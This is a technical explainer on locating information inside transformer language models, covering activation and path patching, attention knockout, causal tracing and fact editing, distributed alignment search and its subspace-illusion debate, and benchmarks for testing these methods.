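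Researchers can separate a component's own effect from such reactions with path patching, which lets the replaced output reach only one chosen later component while everything else keeps its original input. Path patching also shows whether a component affects the answer directly or through another component. There are far more possible paths than components, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole residual stream vectors.

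### Measuring the effect

Recovery also depends on which output researchers measure. In the four-position example, the probability of "yes" is 1.1% in the recipient run and 98.9% in the donor run. Patching position 2 raises it to 97.1%, a recovery of 98% instead of 89%. Patching position 4 raises it to 2.9%, a recovery of 2% instead of 11%. The same change in logits moves a probability less near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so measuring probability overstates the effect of patching position 2 and understates the effect of patching position 4.

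Measuring recovery by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If a patch lowered the recipient's logit difference from −4.5 to −6.5, the probability of "yes" would fall from 1.1% to 0.15%. Recovery would be −22% by logit difference but only −1% by probability. Zhang and Nanda used matched prompts to look for two heads that lower the correct name's score in GPT-2 small. They found both with logit differences but only one with probabilities, so they recommend logit differences.

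However, any form of recovery becomes unreliable if the donor and recipient give nearly the same output. If the gap is only 0.05 logits, a patch that changes the logit difference by 0.04 has a recovery of 80%, although it changes the odds by just 4%. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* by excluding pairs with a gap below 0.1 logits, and repeated the check with limits of 0.05 and 0.25.

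Patching one layer at a time can miss a computation that several layers share. Zhang and Nanda found that replacing the outputs of a window of adjacent MLPs together gave more pronounced peaks than replacing them separately and adding up the effects. But if the window is five layers wide, a peak centred on layer 16 could come from any combination of layers 14 to 18.

### Following information through the layers

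A patching map of the whole residual stream can show when information moves from one position to another. In the four-position example, recovery starts at 8/9 at position 2 and 1/9 at position 4. After the attention head copies the value from position 2, recovery is 0 at position 2 and 1 at position 4. The vector at position 2 has not changed, but nothing later in the model depends on it.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used such maps to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They chose pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, and looked at which answer it gave after each patch. For example, the donor could ask for two days after Monday and the recipient for three days after Friday. The new answer would then reveal what the patch had transferred:

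| Information from the donor | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Friday + 3 | Monday |
| The number | Friday + 2 | Sunday |
| The day | Monday + 3 | Thursday |
| Both, or the finished answer | Monday + 2 | Wednesday |

Patching the last position at layer 15 of 32 made the model combine the donor's number with the recipient's day in 81% of cases, so the number had already reached that position but the day had not. From about layer 18, the same patch transferred the donor's whole answer. Patching the position of the day's name changed the day until layers 15 to 17 and then had no effect. Feucht and colleagues infer that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last position, where the model combines it with the number. The maps for months and hours showed a similar sequence.

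These maps are limited because the number always arrived at the last position before the day, so patching the whole vector there never transferred the day without the number. To separate the two, the researchers had to patch only some directions within the vector.

In other tasks, information passes through a few intermediate positions. Abdelsalam and colleagues wrote 45 short Python functions and made versions in which a name or comment contradicted the code, for example by saying "odd" where the code tested for even numbers. When four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted the code's output, the contradictions lowered their accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points. Patching between the consistent and contradictory versions gave the following medians.

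| Position | Layer with the highest recovery | Highest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed words | About 2 | 1.01 |
| Intermediate tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3 | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last position | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The results in the first and last rows are nearly inevitable. Before attention has moved any information, the prompts differ only at the changed words, so patching all of them amounts to running the donor prompt. By the end of the model, only the last position can affect the answer. The main finding is in the middle row, where half of the runs had at most one intermediate token above the threshold, so most of the later tokens had little effect by themselves. In one example, the important token was the "0" in the code's test for even numbers.

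Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their logic problems. Recovery was highest at the truth value of a fact in early layers, at the last token of the logical expression in middle layers, and at the last token of the question in late layers. The variable names and operators in between had little effect. They included only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly (38% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B), so the pattern may not apply when the model fails.

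Patching every position in a layer at once gives no information about location, because once all the vectors match the donor's, the remaining layers repeat the computation from the donor run. Gupta and colleagues did this in their tabular model and recovered about 100% of the donor's prediction at every layer. They interpret this as a sign of a highly distributed representation, but any transformer would give the same result.

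### Blocking a route

Patching a residual vector changes both what later components at that position receive and what other positions can copy from it. To change only what other positions can copy, researchers can replace just the stored keys and values, as in the experiments on filler tokens and on digits in other bases. They can also block attention from one position to another, which requires no donor prompt.

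Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) use a method called attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. To block position r from attending to position c, they set r's attention score for c to minus infinity in every head of a chosen group of layers, which makes the attention weight zero. If the prediction gets worse, it depended on information that travelled directly from c to r in those layers.

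The remaining weights still have to sum to one, so blocking a position also increases attention elsewhere. In the "yes" prompt of the four-position example, blocking position 2 sends all the head's attention to position 3, and the logit difference falls from 4.5 to 0.5. Blocking position 3 makes the head copy twice as much from position 2, and the logit difference rises to 8.5. Position 3 provides no information about the answer, but blocking it changes the logit difference by as much as blocking position 2 does. Researchers should therefore check whether a change reflects lost information or redirected attention.

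Geva and colleagues tested the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 factual prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They blocked the last position from attending to parts of the prompt, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt had its largest effect in earlier layers, where it reduced that probability by 35–45%. The last position therefore receives the relation, "is owned by", before information about the subject.

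They then examined the vector at the last token of the subject with the logit lens. In the later layers, nearly half of its 50 highest-scoring tokens were words associated with the subject in Wikipedia. For the footballer Joe Montana, these included "NFL" and "quarterback". They also removed the outputs of different components, and the results indicated that early MLPs were the main source of these associations.

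Geva and colleagues combine these results into a three-step account. Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. Attention then brings the relation to the last position of the prompt. Finally, heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right fact from the subject's vector. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions, which leaves about 30% unexplained.

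*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) shows that patching and knockout can check each other. It studies Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. Laya scores each option at a marker token placed before it. When the researchers moved the names to the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the familiar name in 67% of 320 questions. Blocking each marker's attention to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16%. With the original names, accuracy stayed at 90% when this attention was blocked.

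For patching, they copied vectors from the run with the original names into the run with the swapped names. These are the recoveries on half of the questions:

| Vectors replaced | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Descriptions | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

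Both methods place the transfer from names to markers in the same part of the model. Patching the markers at layer 12 fails because they attend to the swapped names again a few layers later, which undoes the patch. Low recovery at an early site can therefore mean that the model later overrides the information there. Probes could already decode the name from the markers at layer 0, well before the layers where restoring the markers had any effect.

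The descriptions show how much the choice of prompts matters. Patching them has almost no effect because their text is the same in both runs, so there is little to transfer. But Laya does use them. When Khan and colleagues blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the model chose the familiar name in 91% of the other half of the questions, up from 75%, so the descriptions had been pulling it towards the correct option.

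Testing components one by one would have made the transfer look minor. Disabling any single head reduced the share of familiar-name choices by at most 9 percentage points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the combined effect. Blocking attention to the name in layer 16 alone reduced the share by 41 points, compared with 51 for layers 14 to 17 together. The researchers had predicted that the transfer would occur in the first third of the network. Laya is small, attends both forwards and backwards, and answered only synthetic questions, so we can infer little about larger language models from the exact layers.

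### Where information originates

High recovery shows that information passes through a site on its way to the answer, but the information may come from elsewhere. A head that only adds up the results of twenty earlier components can have higher recovery than any of them.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy weights instead of activations between models to try to distinguish where information originates from where it is gathered. They use a base model and a version of it specialised by further training in following instructions. They copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from the specialised model into the base model, give both models the same prompt, and measure how much closer the copied weights bring the base model's internal state to the specialised model's.

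To measure this, they first average the difference between the specialised model's residual vectors with and without an instruction, at a chosen layer and position. This gives a direction v. F is the similarity between v and a model's residual vector at that site, and the score of a component c is the average over prompts of

[F(base with c's specialised weights) − F(base)] / [F(specialised) − F(base)].

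This has the same form as recovery, but the weights come from a donor model instead of the activations coming from a donor prompt.

Suppose training has changed an early neuron so that it writes 1 instead of 0 in some direction, and a later head, identical in both models, copies that value to the last position. Transferring either component's activation from the specialised model gives a recovery of 1. Transferring the neuron's weights also gives 1, but transferring the head's weights gives 0 because they were already the same. The difference therefore originates in the neuron, and the head only copies it.

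Sun and colleagues use both kinds of patching to describe a hierarchy for instruction following. Components in shallow layers provide the information, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into a response. They call the shallow components "candidate" sources, which is appropriately cautious because the method finds only the origin of what differs between the two models. It would miss any capability the base model already had, however important. Copying one component's weights can also fail if that component works only together with others that changed.

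### Causal tracing and editing facts

Much of the interest in patching comes from research on where language models store facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, in which they added noise to the subject of a factual statement and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Among the MLPs, restoration had the strongest effect in early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token. They concluded that the MLPs there recall the fact, and developed ROME, which changes a fact by altering one MLP's weights. They chose which layer to edit partly from the causal tracing results.

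This reasoning assumes that the best layer to edit is the one tracing identifies. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the amount of recovery at a layer was largely unrelated to how well an edit worked there, as Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) recount in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*.

In the four-position example, position 4 has a recovery of only 1/9, yet adding 9 to its second coordinate changes the "no" prompt's logit difference from −4.5 to 4.5. The edit works because later layers use that coordinate, even though the model normally stores little there. Patching measures the effect of a difference the model produces, while an edit can add a much larger one.

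Benz and colleagues found an edit that seems to change the model's answer without replacing the stored fact. GPT-2 XL normally completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" first becomes the logit lens's top prediction at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the answer to "Germany", the new answer became the top prediction at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored fact, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. Causal tracing would have selected layer 7 for this prompt, but editing there gave similar results.

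Benz and colleagues also found that the traced layer depends on the wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing pointed to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle in Seattle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are a few examples from one old model, and Benz and colleagues say that firm conclusions would require a systematic study. The traced layers did tend to fall in the same general region of the network.

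Other evidence also weakens the original claim that a fact is stored in a few middle MLPs. The peak that suggested this mostly disappeared when Zhang and Nanda used matched prompts instead of noise, and Geva and colleagues assign important roles to earlier MLPs and to the attention heads that extract the fact. Causal tracing can still help identify which activations affect an answer, but researchers choosing a layer to edit should compare edits at several layers directly and test each edit on reworded prompts and unrelated facts.

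## Which directions at a position hold the information?

Patching a whole residual vector can show that a site matters, but not which part of the vector matters. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues encountered this problem in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how Qwen2.5-7B completes prompts such as "The maximum of 55 and 33 is". They replaced the vector at the last digit of the second number with the one from a donor prompt that had 70 instead of 33. If the patch had transferred only the number's size, the model should have treated the second number as larger and copied it from the prompt, answering 33. It answered 30 because the vector also carried the donor's last digit, 0.

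Across 400 tests, patching the whole vector produced the right first digit 98% of the time but the right number 11.5% of the time. Patching along one direction of the 3,584-dimensional stream produced each about 79% of the time.

Whole attention heads and MLPs can also be too coarse a unit of analysis. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split each component's weight matrices into perpendicular directions and found that a small subset of these directions closely reproduced the model's behaviour on standard tasks. Even heads known for copying names performed several overlapping functions along different directions.

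### Patching along a direction

To patch along a direction v of length one, researchers change only how much of v the recipient's vector contains:

patched = recipient + (v · donor − v · recipient) v.

The components perpendicular to v keep their original values. To patch a subspace, researchers add one such term for each of several mutually perpendicular directions. At position 2 of the four-position example, patching along (0, 0, 1) gives a recovery of 8/9, the same as patching the whole vector, because the prompts' vectors at that position differ only in the third coordinate.

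In a real model, researchers have to find v first. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it from the effects of patching:

1. Choose a variable that the model might compute, such as which of two names comes first. Collect pairs of prompts in which it differs, and work out what the model should answer if only that variable changed.
2. Choose a site and a number of directions, and start with random perpendicular directions.
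3. Patch along them from one prompt of each pair into the other.
4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to make the predicted answers more probable, keeping the model's own weights fixed. Repeat steps 3 and 4.
5. Test the final directions on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer. A patch that moves the logit difference from −4.5 to −0.5 has a recovery of 44%, but it doesn't count towards interchange accuracy because the answer stays the same.

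Standard DAS requires choosing the number of directions in advance, but some versions learn it, including the one in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026). The restriction to linear subspaces is important because this kind of analysis becomes vacuous when the learned map can take any form, according to a 2025 result cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

### A direction that works at an unused position

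At position 3 of the four-position example, the "yes" vector is (1, 3, 0) and the "no" vector is (1, −3, 0). Swapping the whole vector has no effect, because later layers use only the third coordinate at this position, and it is zero in both vectors. But patching from "yes" to "no" along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2 adds (0, 3, 3) to the "no" vector, because the two vectors differ by 6/√2 along v. The "no" vector becomes (1, 0, 3), the logit difference rises from −4.5 to −0.5 + 2 × (−2 + 3) = 1.5, and the model answers "yes".

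The direction combines two coordinates. One tracks the answer but doesn't affect later layers. The other is dormant, meaning that it never varies in natural runs, though it would affect later layers if it did. Patching along either coordinate alone has no effect. Patching along the mixture uses the difference in the answer-tracking coordinate to change the value of the dormant one, which then affects later layers.

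DAS would find this direction. If a and b are the second and third coordinates of v, the patch changes the third coordinate of the vector by 6ab, which is largest when a and b are equal. Interchange accuracy would be 100%, since patching from "no" to "yes" also reverses the answer. Checking the vector's length would not reveal the problem either, because the patched vector (1, 0, 3) is exactly as long as the original (1, −3, 0). As *Whose Effect Is It?* points out, an edit along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two vectors.

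### Name order in GPT-2 Small

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this illusion in a real model, GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model answers "Mary". Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the last position indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to attend to the other name. The donor prompts reversed the names in the first sentence, so a patch that transferred only their order should make the model answer "John".

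Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the neuron activations of that layer's MLP. The MLP seemed to play no significant part in the task. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A 100% reduction would make the two names equally likely.

| What they patched at the last position | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
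|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 stream coordinates, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space cannot affect its output. The learned direction in the MLP relied heavily on those dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect did not depend on what the MLP had learned.

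In the residual stream, removing the unread part made little difference. The researchers also calculated, without DAS, the direction that most changes where the name-copying heads attend. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream because every earlier contribution to a position passes through it. Doing so reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since position 3 in the four-position example is also a residual stream site.

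Dormant directions may also explain why editing a fact can succeed at layers where tracing finds little. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit had nearly the same effect as a related intervention along one direction of an MLP's neurons. Removing the unread part of that direction eliminated almost all of the intervention's effect. An edit can therefore create a new route to an answer in a layer that does not store the fact.

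### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". In their own DAS experiments on name order, interchange accuracy was 70% in the main residual stream and 4% in the MLP activations. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything, so they think the method gave the right result.

They also criticise the other measure because, like recovery, it exaggerates tiny changes when it divides by a small difference. But GPT-2 Small started with an average logit difference of about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. That is a large effect for a layer that normally contributes so little.

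Their main argument is that good directions would also fail a test that removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output. They use a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The direction (0, 0, 1) carries the signal, but the output depends only on the hidden vector's component along (0, 2, 1), and the projection of (0, 0, 1) onto that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, patching along (0, 0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 5. Using only (0, 0.4, 0.2) changes it to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

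The 20% arises only because (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length less than one, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse, but with the rescaled vector the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the good direction passes. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which Makelov and colleagues call illusory, also passes because its read part lies along the same line. The test therefore cannot separate good directions from illusory ones in this network, though not for the reason Wu and colleagues give. It is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, whose output depends on up to 768 dimensions instead of one.

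Researchers also disagree about interpretation. Position 3 in the four-position example can be described as containing two routes that cancel, since the "yes" vector's parts along (0, 1, 1)/√2 and (0, −1, 1)/√2 contribute 1.5 and −1.5 to the third coordinate. Wu and colleagues consider such structure a fact about the network that interpretability methods should be able to discover. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but doubt that real models often contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The choice of description matters little for finding where an answer comes from, because position 3 contributes nothing in a natural run either way.

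Wu and colleagues are right that the separate experiment on patching facts was weak. It trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction only had to produce one particular answer. The experiment on name order doesn't have this problem, because it tested directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Its central finding, that a learned patch can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use, stands. But the reply shows that this is no reason to distrust every direction DAS finds, and both groups located name order in the residual stream at the same layer.

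### Order in stories about beliefs

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested subspaces and whole vectors at the same sites. The researchers gave the 80-layer Llama-3-70B short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and asked what one character believed a container held. They hypothesised that the model marks each person, container and drink as first or second. To answer, it would find the right drink's mark, look back to the drink with that mark and copy the word.

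They tested this at the last position of the prompt. In one example, the recipient's answer was coffee, the second drink in its story, and the donor's answer was tea, the first drink in another story. If the patch transferred the word, the model would answer "tea". If it transferred only the mark "first", the model would answer "beer", the first drink in the recipient's story, which is wrong for both prompts. Patching at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced the equivalent of "beer", while patching after layer 56 produced the donor's word in all 80 cases. The last position therefore holds the drink's place in the order at earlier layers than it holds the answer itself.

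Prakash and colleagues also replaced each drink's vector with the vector for the same word in the other drink's position in the story. This made the model choose the other drink, most reliably at layers 33 to 38. Because the words were the same, the patch must have transferred information about order or about which person and container belonged with each drink.

Patching low-rank subspaces gave the same results as patching whole vectors. To find these subspaces, Prakash and colleagues collected vectors from 500 prompts, calculated the perpendicular directions that best describe how the vectors vary (their singular vectors), and learned which of these to keep, with a penalty for keeping more. This makes the illusion less likely than using DAS would. At position 3 in the four-position example, the singular vectors are the original axes, so the method could keep or drop the second and third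 coordinates but not combine them into the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2.

The directions did not carry over to BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, where the order information appeared at similar layers but in significantly different subspaces. The researchers also found the same mechanism in the larger Llama-3.1-405B and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, but in those models they patched only whole vectors.

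### Comparing two numbers

Hindupur and colleagues also worked out how Qwen2.5-7B compares the two numbers. Its vectors for different numbers lie along a curve, but the model compares them mainly using directions that track each number's size. A head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the second number's position, where the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions. MLP neurons then compare the sizes, first within limited ranges of numbers and then across the whole range.

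The table shows how often patching made the model give the right first digit, depending on which number differed in the donor.

| What they patched | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| One learned direction at the same site | 94.0% | – |
| Whole vector at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Plane containing both size directions, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |

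At the second number's position, two directions do almost as well as the whole vector, which is strong evidence that they contain the information needed for the comparison. The result at the first number's position is harder to interpret because the learned direction does far better than the whole vector, as the illusory direction did in GPT-2's MLP.

A direction can legitimately outperform the whole vector, for example if other parts of the donor's vector work against the change. Hindupur and colleagues therefore treat the whole-vector result as a reference, not an upper limit. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole vector. But a gap between 7% and 94% needs an explanation. One useful test would be to split the direction into the part that the layer-14 head reads and the part that it doesn't.

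Two other results support the direction but don't settle the question. A second training run from a different starting point found almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 and the same accuracy. The vector's component along this direction also tracks the number's size. But the illusory direction at position 3 in the four-position example would give the same two results, since repeated searches would find it every time and the vector's component along it tracks the answer. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that DAS may find shortcuts, and they claim only that their directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs them.

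### Testing a learned direction

Comparing a direction with the whole vector at the same site takes only one extra patch per pair. If patching the whole vector has no effect but patching the direction does, the direction patch probably creates a new route or separates two routes whose effects normally cancel. Researchers can also choose directions without measuring patching effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the space into subspaces that share as little information as possible. It would not separate (0, 1, 1)/√2 from (0, −1, 1)/√2 at position 3, because the value along one determines the value along the other.

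Patched vectors should also resemble natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, measures how far a patched vector is from the average, relative to how much natural vectors vary in each direction. At position 3, the third coordinate never varies, so any change to it would stand out. Researchers should use natural vectors to set the threshold for an unusual distance, because an ordinary vector with 768 independent coordinates would typically be about 28 standard deviations from the average.

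Tests on new prompts are as important for DAS as for probes. When Hindupur and colleagues trained on 16 examples, one of the directions they learned had an interchange accuracy of 100% on those examples but 68.8% on new ones, so they used 128 examples instead.

Finally, researchers should repeat the search where it ought to fail. When Wu and colleagues searched the 16 positions before the last one together, just before name order emerged, interchange accuracy was only 3%. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) trains a second direction for every site on the same prompts with the labels flipped. If such a control works as well as the real direction, the search may be able to produce any answer researchers ask for. They should also check that a direction has no effect when its own variable stays the same. In the number task, patching along the first number's direction never produced the predicted answer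 when only the second number differed, and the same held with the numbers swapped. Hindupur and colleagues rejected another learned direction because it partly encoded which number was larger instead of the second number's size.

DAS can fail even with many directions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the digit carried between columns in addition. The learned subspaces covered about half of the stream's dimensions, but interchange accuracy on new problems was only 1.6% in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The model may still represent the carry, but at several positions at once or in a form that no linear subspace can isolate.

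## How can a localisation method itself be tested?

Researchers can't check a localisation method's results on an ordinary language model against a known answer, because nobody knows in advance where the model holds the information for a task. They can still test the method on models built to have a known mechanism, compare it with other methods on shared tasks, run it where there is nothing to find, and check whether its results predict what an intervention will do.

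### Models with a known mechanism

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. One program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction. The first MLP writes the "x" coordinate. The second attention layer averages it over the positions so far and writes the result to the fraction coordinate.

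For the text "x a c x", the "x" coordinate is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Patching the first "x" coordinate from 1 to 0 just before the second attention layer must change the fractions to 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. The same patch after that layer must leave the fractions unchanged. A probe should also fail to find the fraction at the last position before that layer, because the vector there contains only that position's token and its place in the text. If the probe succeeds, it must be relying on some regularity in the test texts.

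However, compiled models are unrealistically tidy because they have no layer normalisation and the compiler reserves separate directions for every variable in the program. A maximum-activation count depends on the choice of axes, so it would look more reliable in these models than in trained ones. Lindner and colleagues compressed some models by training a projection into a smaller stream while freezing all other weights. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in overlapping directions.

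Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to implement known mechanisms, 85 of which were taken from compiled programs. They assigned each step of a mechanism to a particular attention head or MLP. During training, they swapped that component's activation between two inputs and penalised the model if its output differed from what the same swap would produce in the original program.

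A model can give the right output, and respond correctly when the assigned component is swapped, while other components still take part in the computation. Suppose the model should compute 3x + 2, and the assigned component writes 3x while two others write x and 2 − x. The output is right, and swapping the assigned component has the right effect, but swapping either of the others also changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the unassigned components and penalised any resulting change in the output.

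They then tested five methods for finding which connections between components matter, on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by patching, did better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient, did poorly, but a version that averages the gradient over several points between the original and patched activations did about as well as ACDC.

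Gupta and colleagues regard their models as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on large language models. But they found unusually small gradients in these models, possibly because they trained every model until all the swaps gave the right output. A gradient-based method could therefore fail because of how they planted the mechanism. The planted mechanism is also exact only for swaps. An unassigned component that always adds the same amount passes the training test, but setting its output to zero can change the answer.

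### Benchmarks on trained models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, uses ordinary trained models. In its causal-variable track, a method must find the part of a vector that holds a given variable. The score is interchange accuracy.

One task uses multiple-choice questions with arbitrary letters as labels. Suppose the recipient's options are labelled X, C, P and A, with C correct, and the donor's are labelled K, B, Q and D, with D correct. A patch that transfers the correct option's position should make the model answer A, the recipient's fourth label, while a patch that transfers the letter itself should make it answer D.

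The table shows interchange accuracy for Gemma 2 2B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The random subspaces and the last row come from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), an update from November 2026.

| What the patch replaces | Letter of the answer | Place of the answer | Carry in two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 29 (35) |
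| Random subspace | 19 (28) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |
| Learned choice of coordinates | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 33 (43) |
| Learned choice of SAE features | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 32 (44) |
| Subspace from DAS | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 31 (35) |
| Subspace from Muratore and Mathis | 94 (99) | 76 (92) | 38 (46) |

The score for random subspaces is a floor, the part of each method's score to discount. In Gemma, every method scores fairly close to this floor on the carry, so either the methods miss the carry or Gemma doesn't hold it in one place. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS averages 54% on the carry, against a floor of 26%. SAE features do no better than ordinary coordinates. Each layer's score is the best from a few fixed token positions, so the benchmark tests the search for directions more thoroughly than the search for positions.

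A higher score can also come from a more flexible method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team added non-linear functions to DAS and raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70% in Llama-3.1-8B. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods are expressive enough to find variables that the model doesn't contain, and they ask for more controls before anyone accepts such gains as better localisation.

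Muratore and Mathis show that a gap between two methods' scores can also come from the training data. Unlike DAS, their method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a patch should change them. It takes the target from the model's own probabilities on the donor prompt. In the published comparison, it often scores higher than DAS, but the two perform equally well with the same data and amount of training. Most of the advantage came from having more donor prompts to choose from.

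They also found a case where the benchmark gave the worse of two subspaces a higher score. On science questions, they trained one subspace to reproduce the model's own answers and another to produce the correct answers. When the model had answered the donor question wrongly, patching the first subspace transferred its wrong answer in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 72.1% for the second. The first therefore captured more of what the model was doing. Yet the second scored slightly higher on the benchmark (71.5% against 70.0%), which includes only questions that the model answers correctly.

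A subspace that scores highly on one task may work less well when the task changes slightly. Muratore and Mathis took subspaces trained on the multiple-choice task and replaced the option letters with digits. Patching from a prompt with digits into one with letters still transferred the answer's position in 92–96% of pairs. When the recipient prompt had digits, patching transferred the position in only 45–49% of pairs, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. The model must therefore also rely on something outside these subspaces when the options have digits.

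### Null cases, repetition and prediction

Untrained networks provide a null case for any method, as they did for the probes in the study of digits in other bases. Untrained networks are harder to use with patching, because they give nearly the same logit difference for both prompts, which makes recovery unreliable. Researchers can report the raw change in logits instead.

Random subspaces are a convenient control for patching in a trained model, but a lenient one, because DAS searches for a direction that changes the answer and a random direction is not optimised. Because of the subspace illusion, researchers should also run the same search where it should find nothing.

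Researchers also need to know how much a result varies when they repeat it. They can rerun the method with a different random seed, use different prompts, or retrain the model. When Muratore and Mathis trained the same subspace three times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. They ran most of the comparisons in their main table only once, so a one-point lead in that table is weak evidence of a real difference.

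A localisation result can reverse when the prompts change. In the 2025 competition, Nikankin and colleagues found that some connections seemed to help the right answer in one sample of prompts and hurt it in another. They drew many random samples from the training prompts and discarded connections whose effect did not have a consistent sign across samples. Together with two other changes, this gave some of the competition's best results. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, however, the selected connections reproduced the model's behaviour much less well than those from simpler methods. Their distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 to 0.16 for the simpler methods, where 0 is perfect.

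Finally, researchers can write down what an intervention should do before they run it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Predicting in advance is especially valuable after a search over thousands of sites, because some site will nearly always fit an explanation chosen afterwards. The prediction should include the size of the effect as well as its direction. When Gao and Gao disabled seven heads in their label task, the logit difference fell by less than the range they had predicted, which showed that the heads' direct contributions had overstated their importance.

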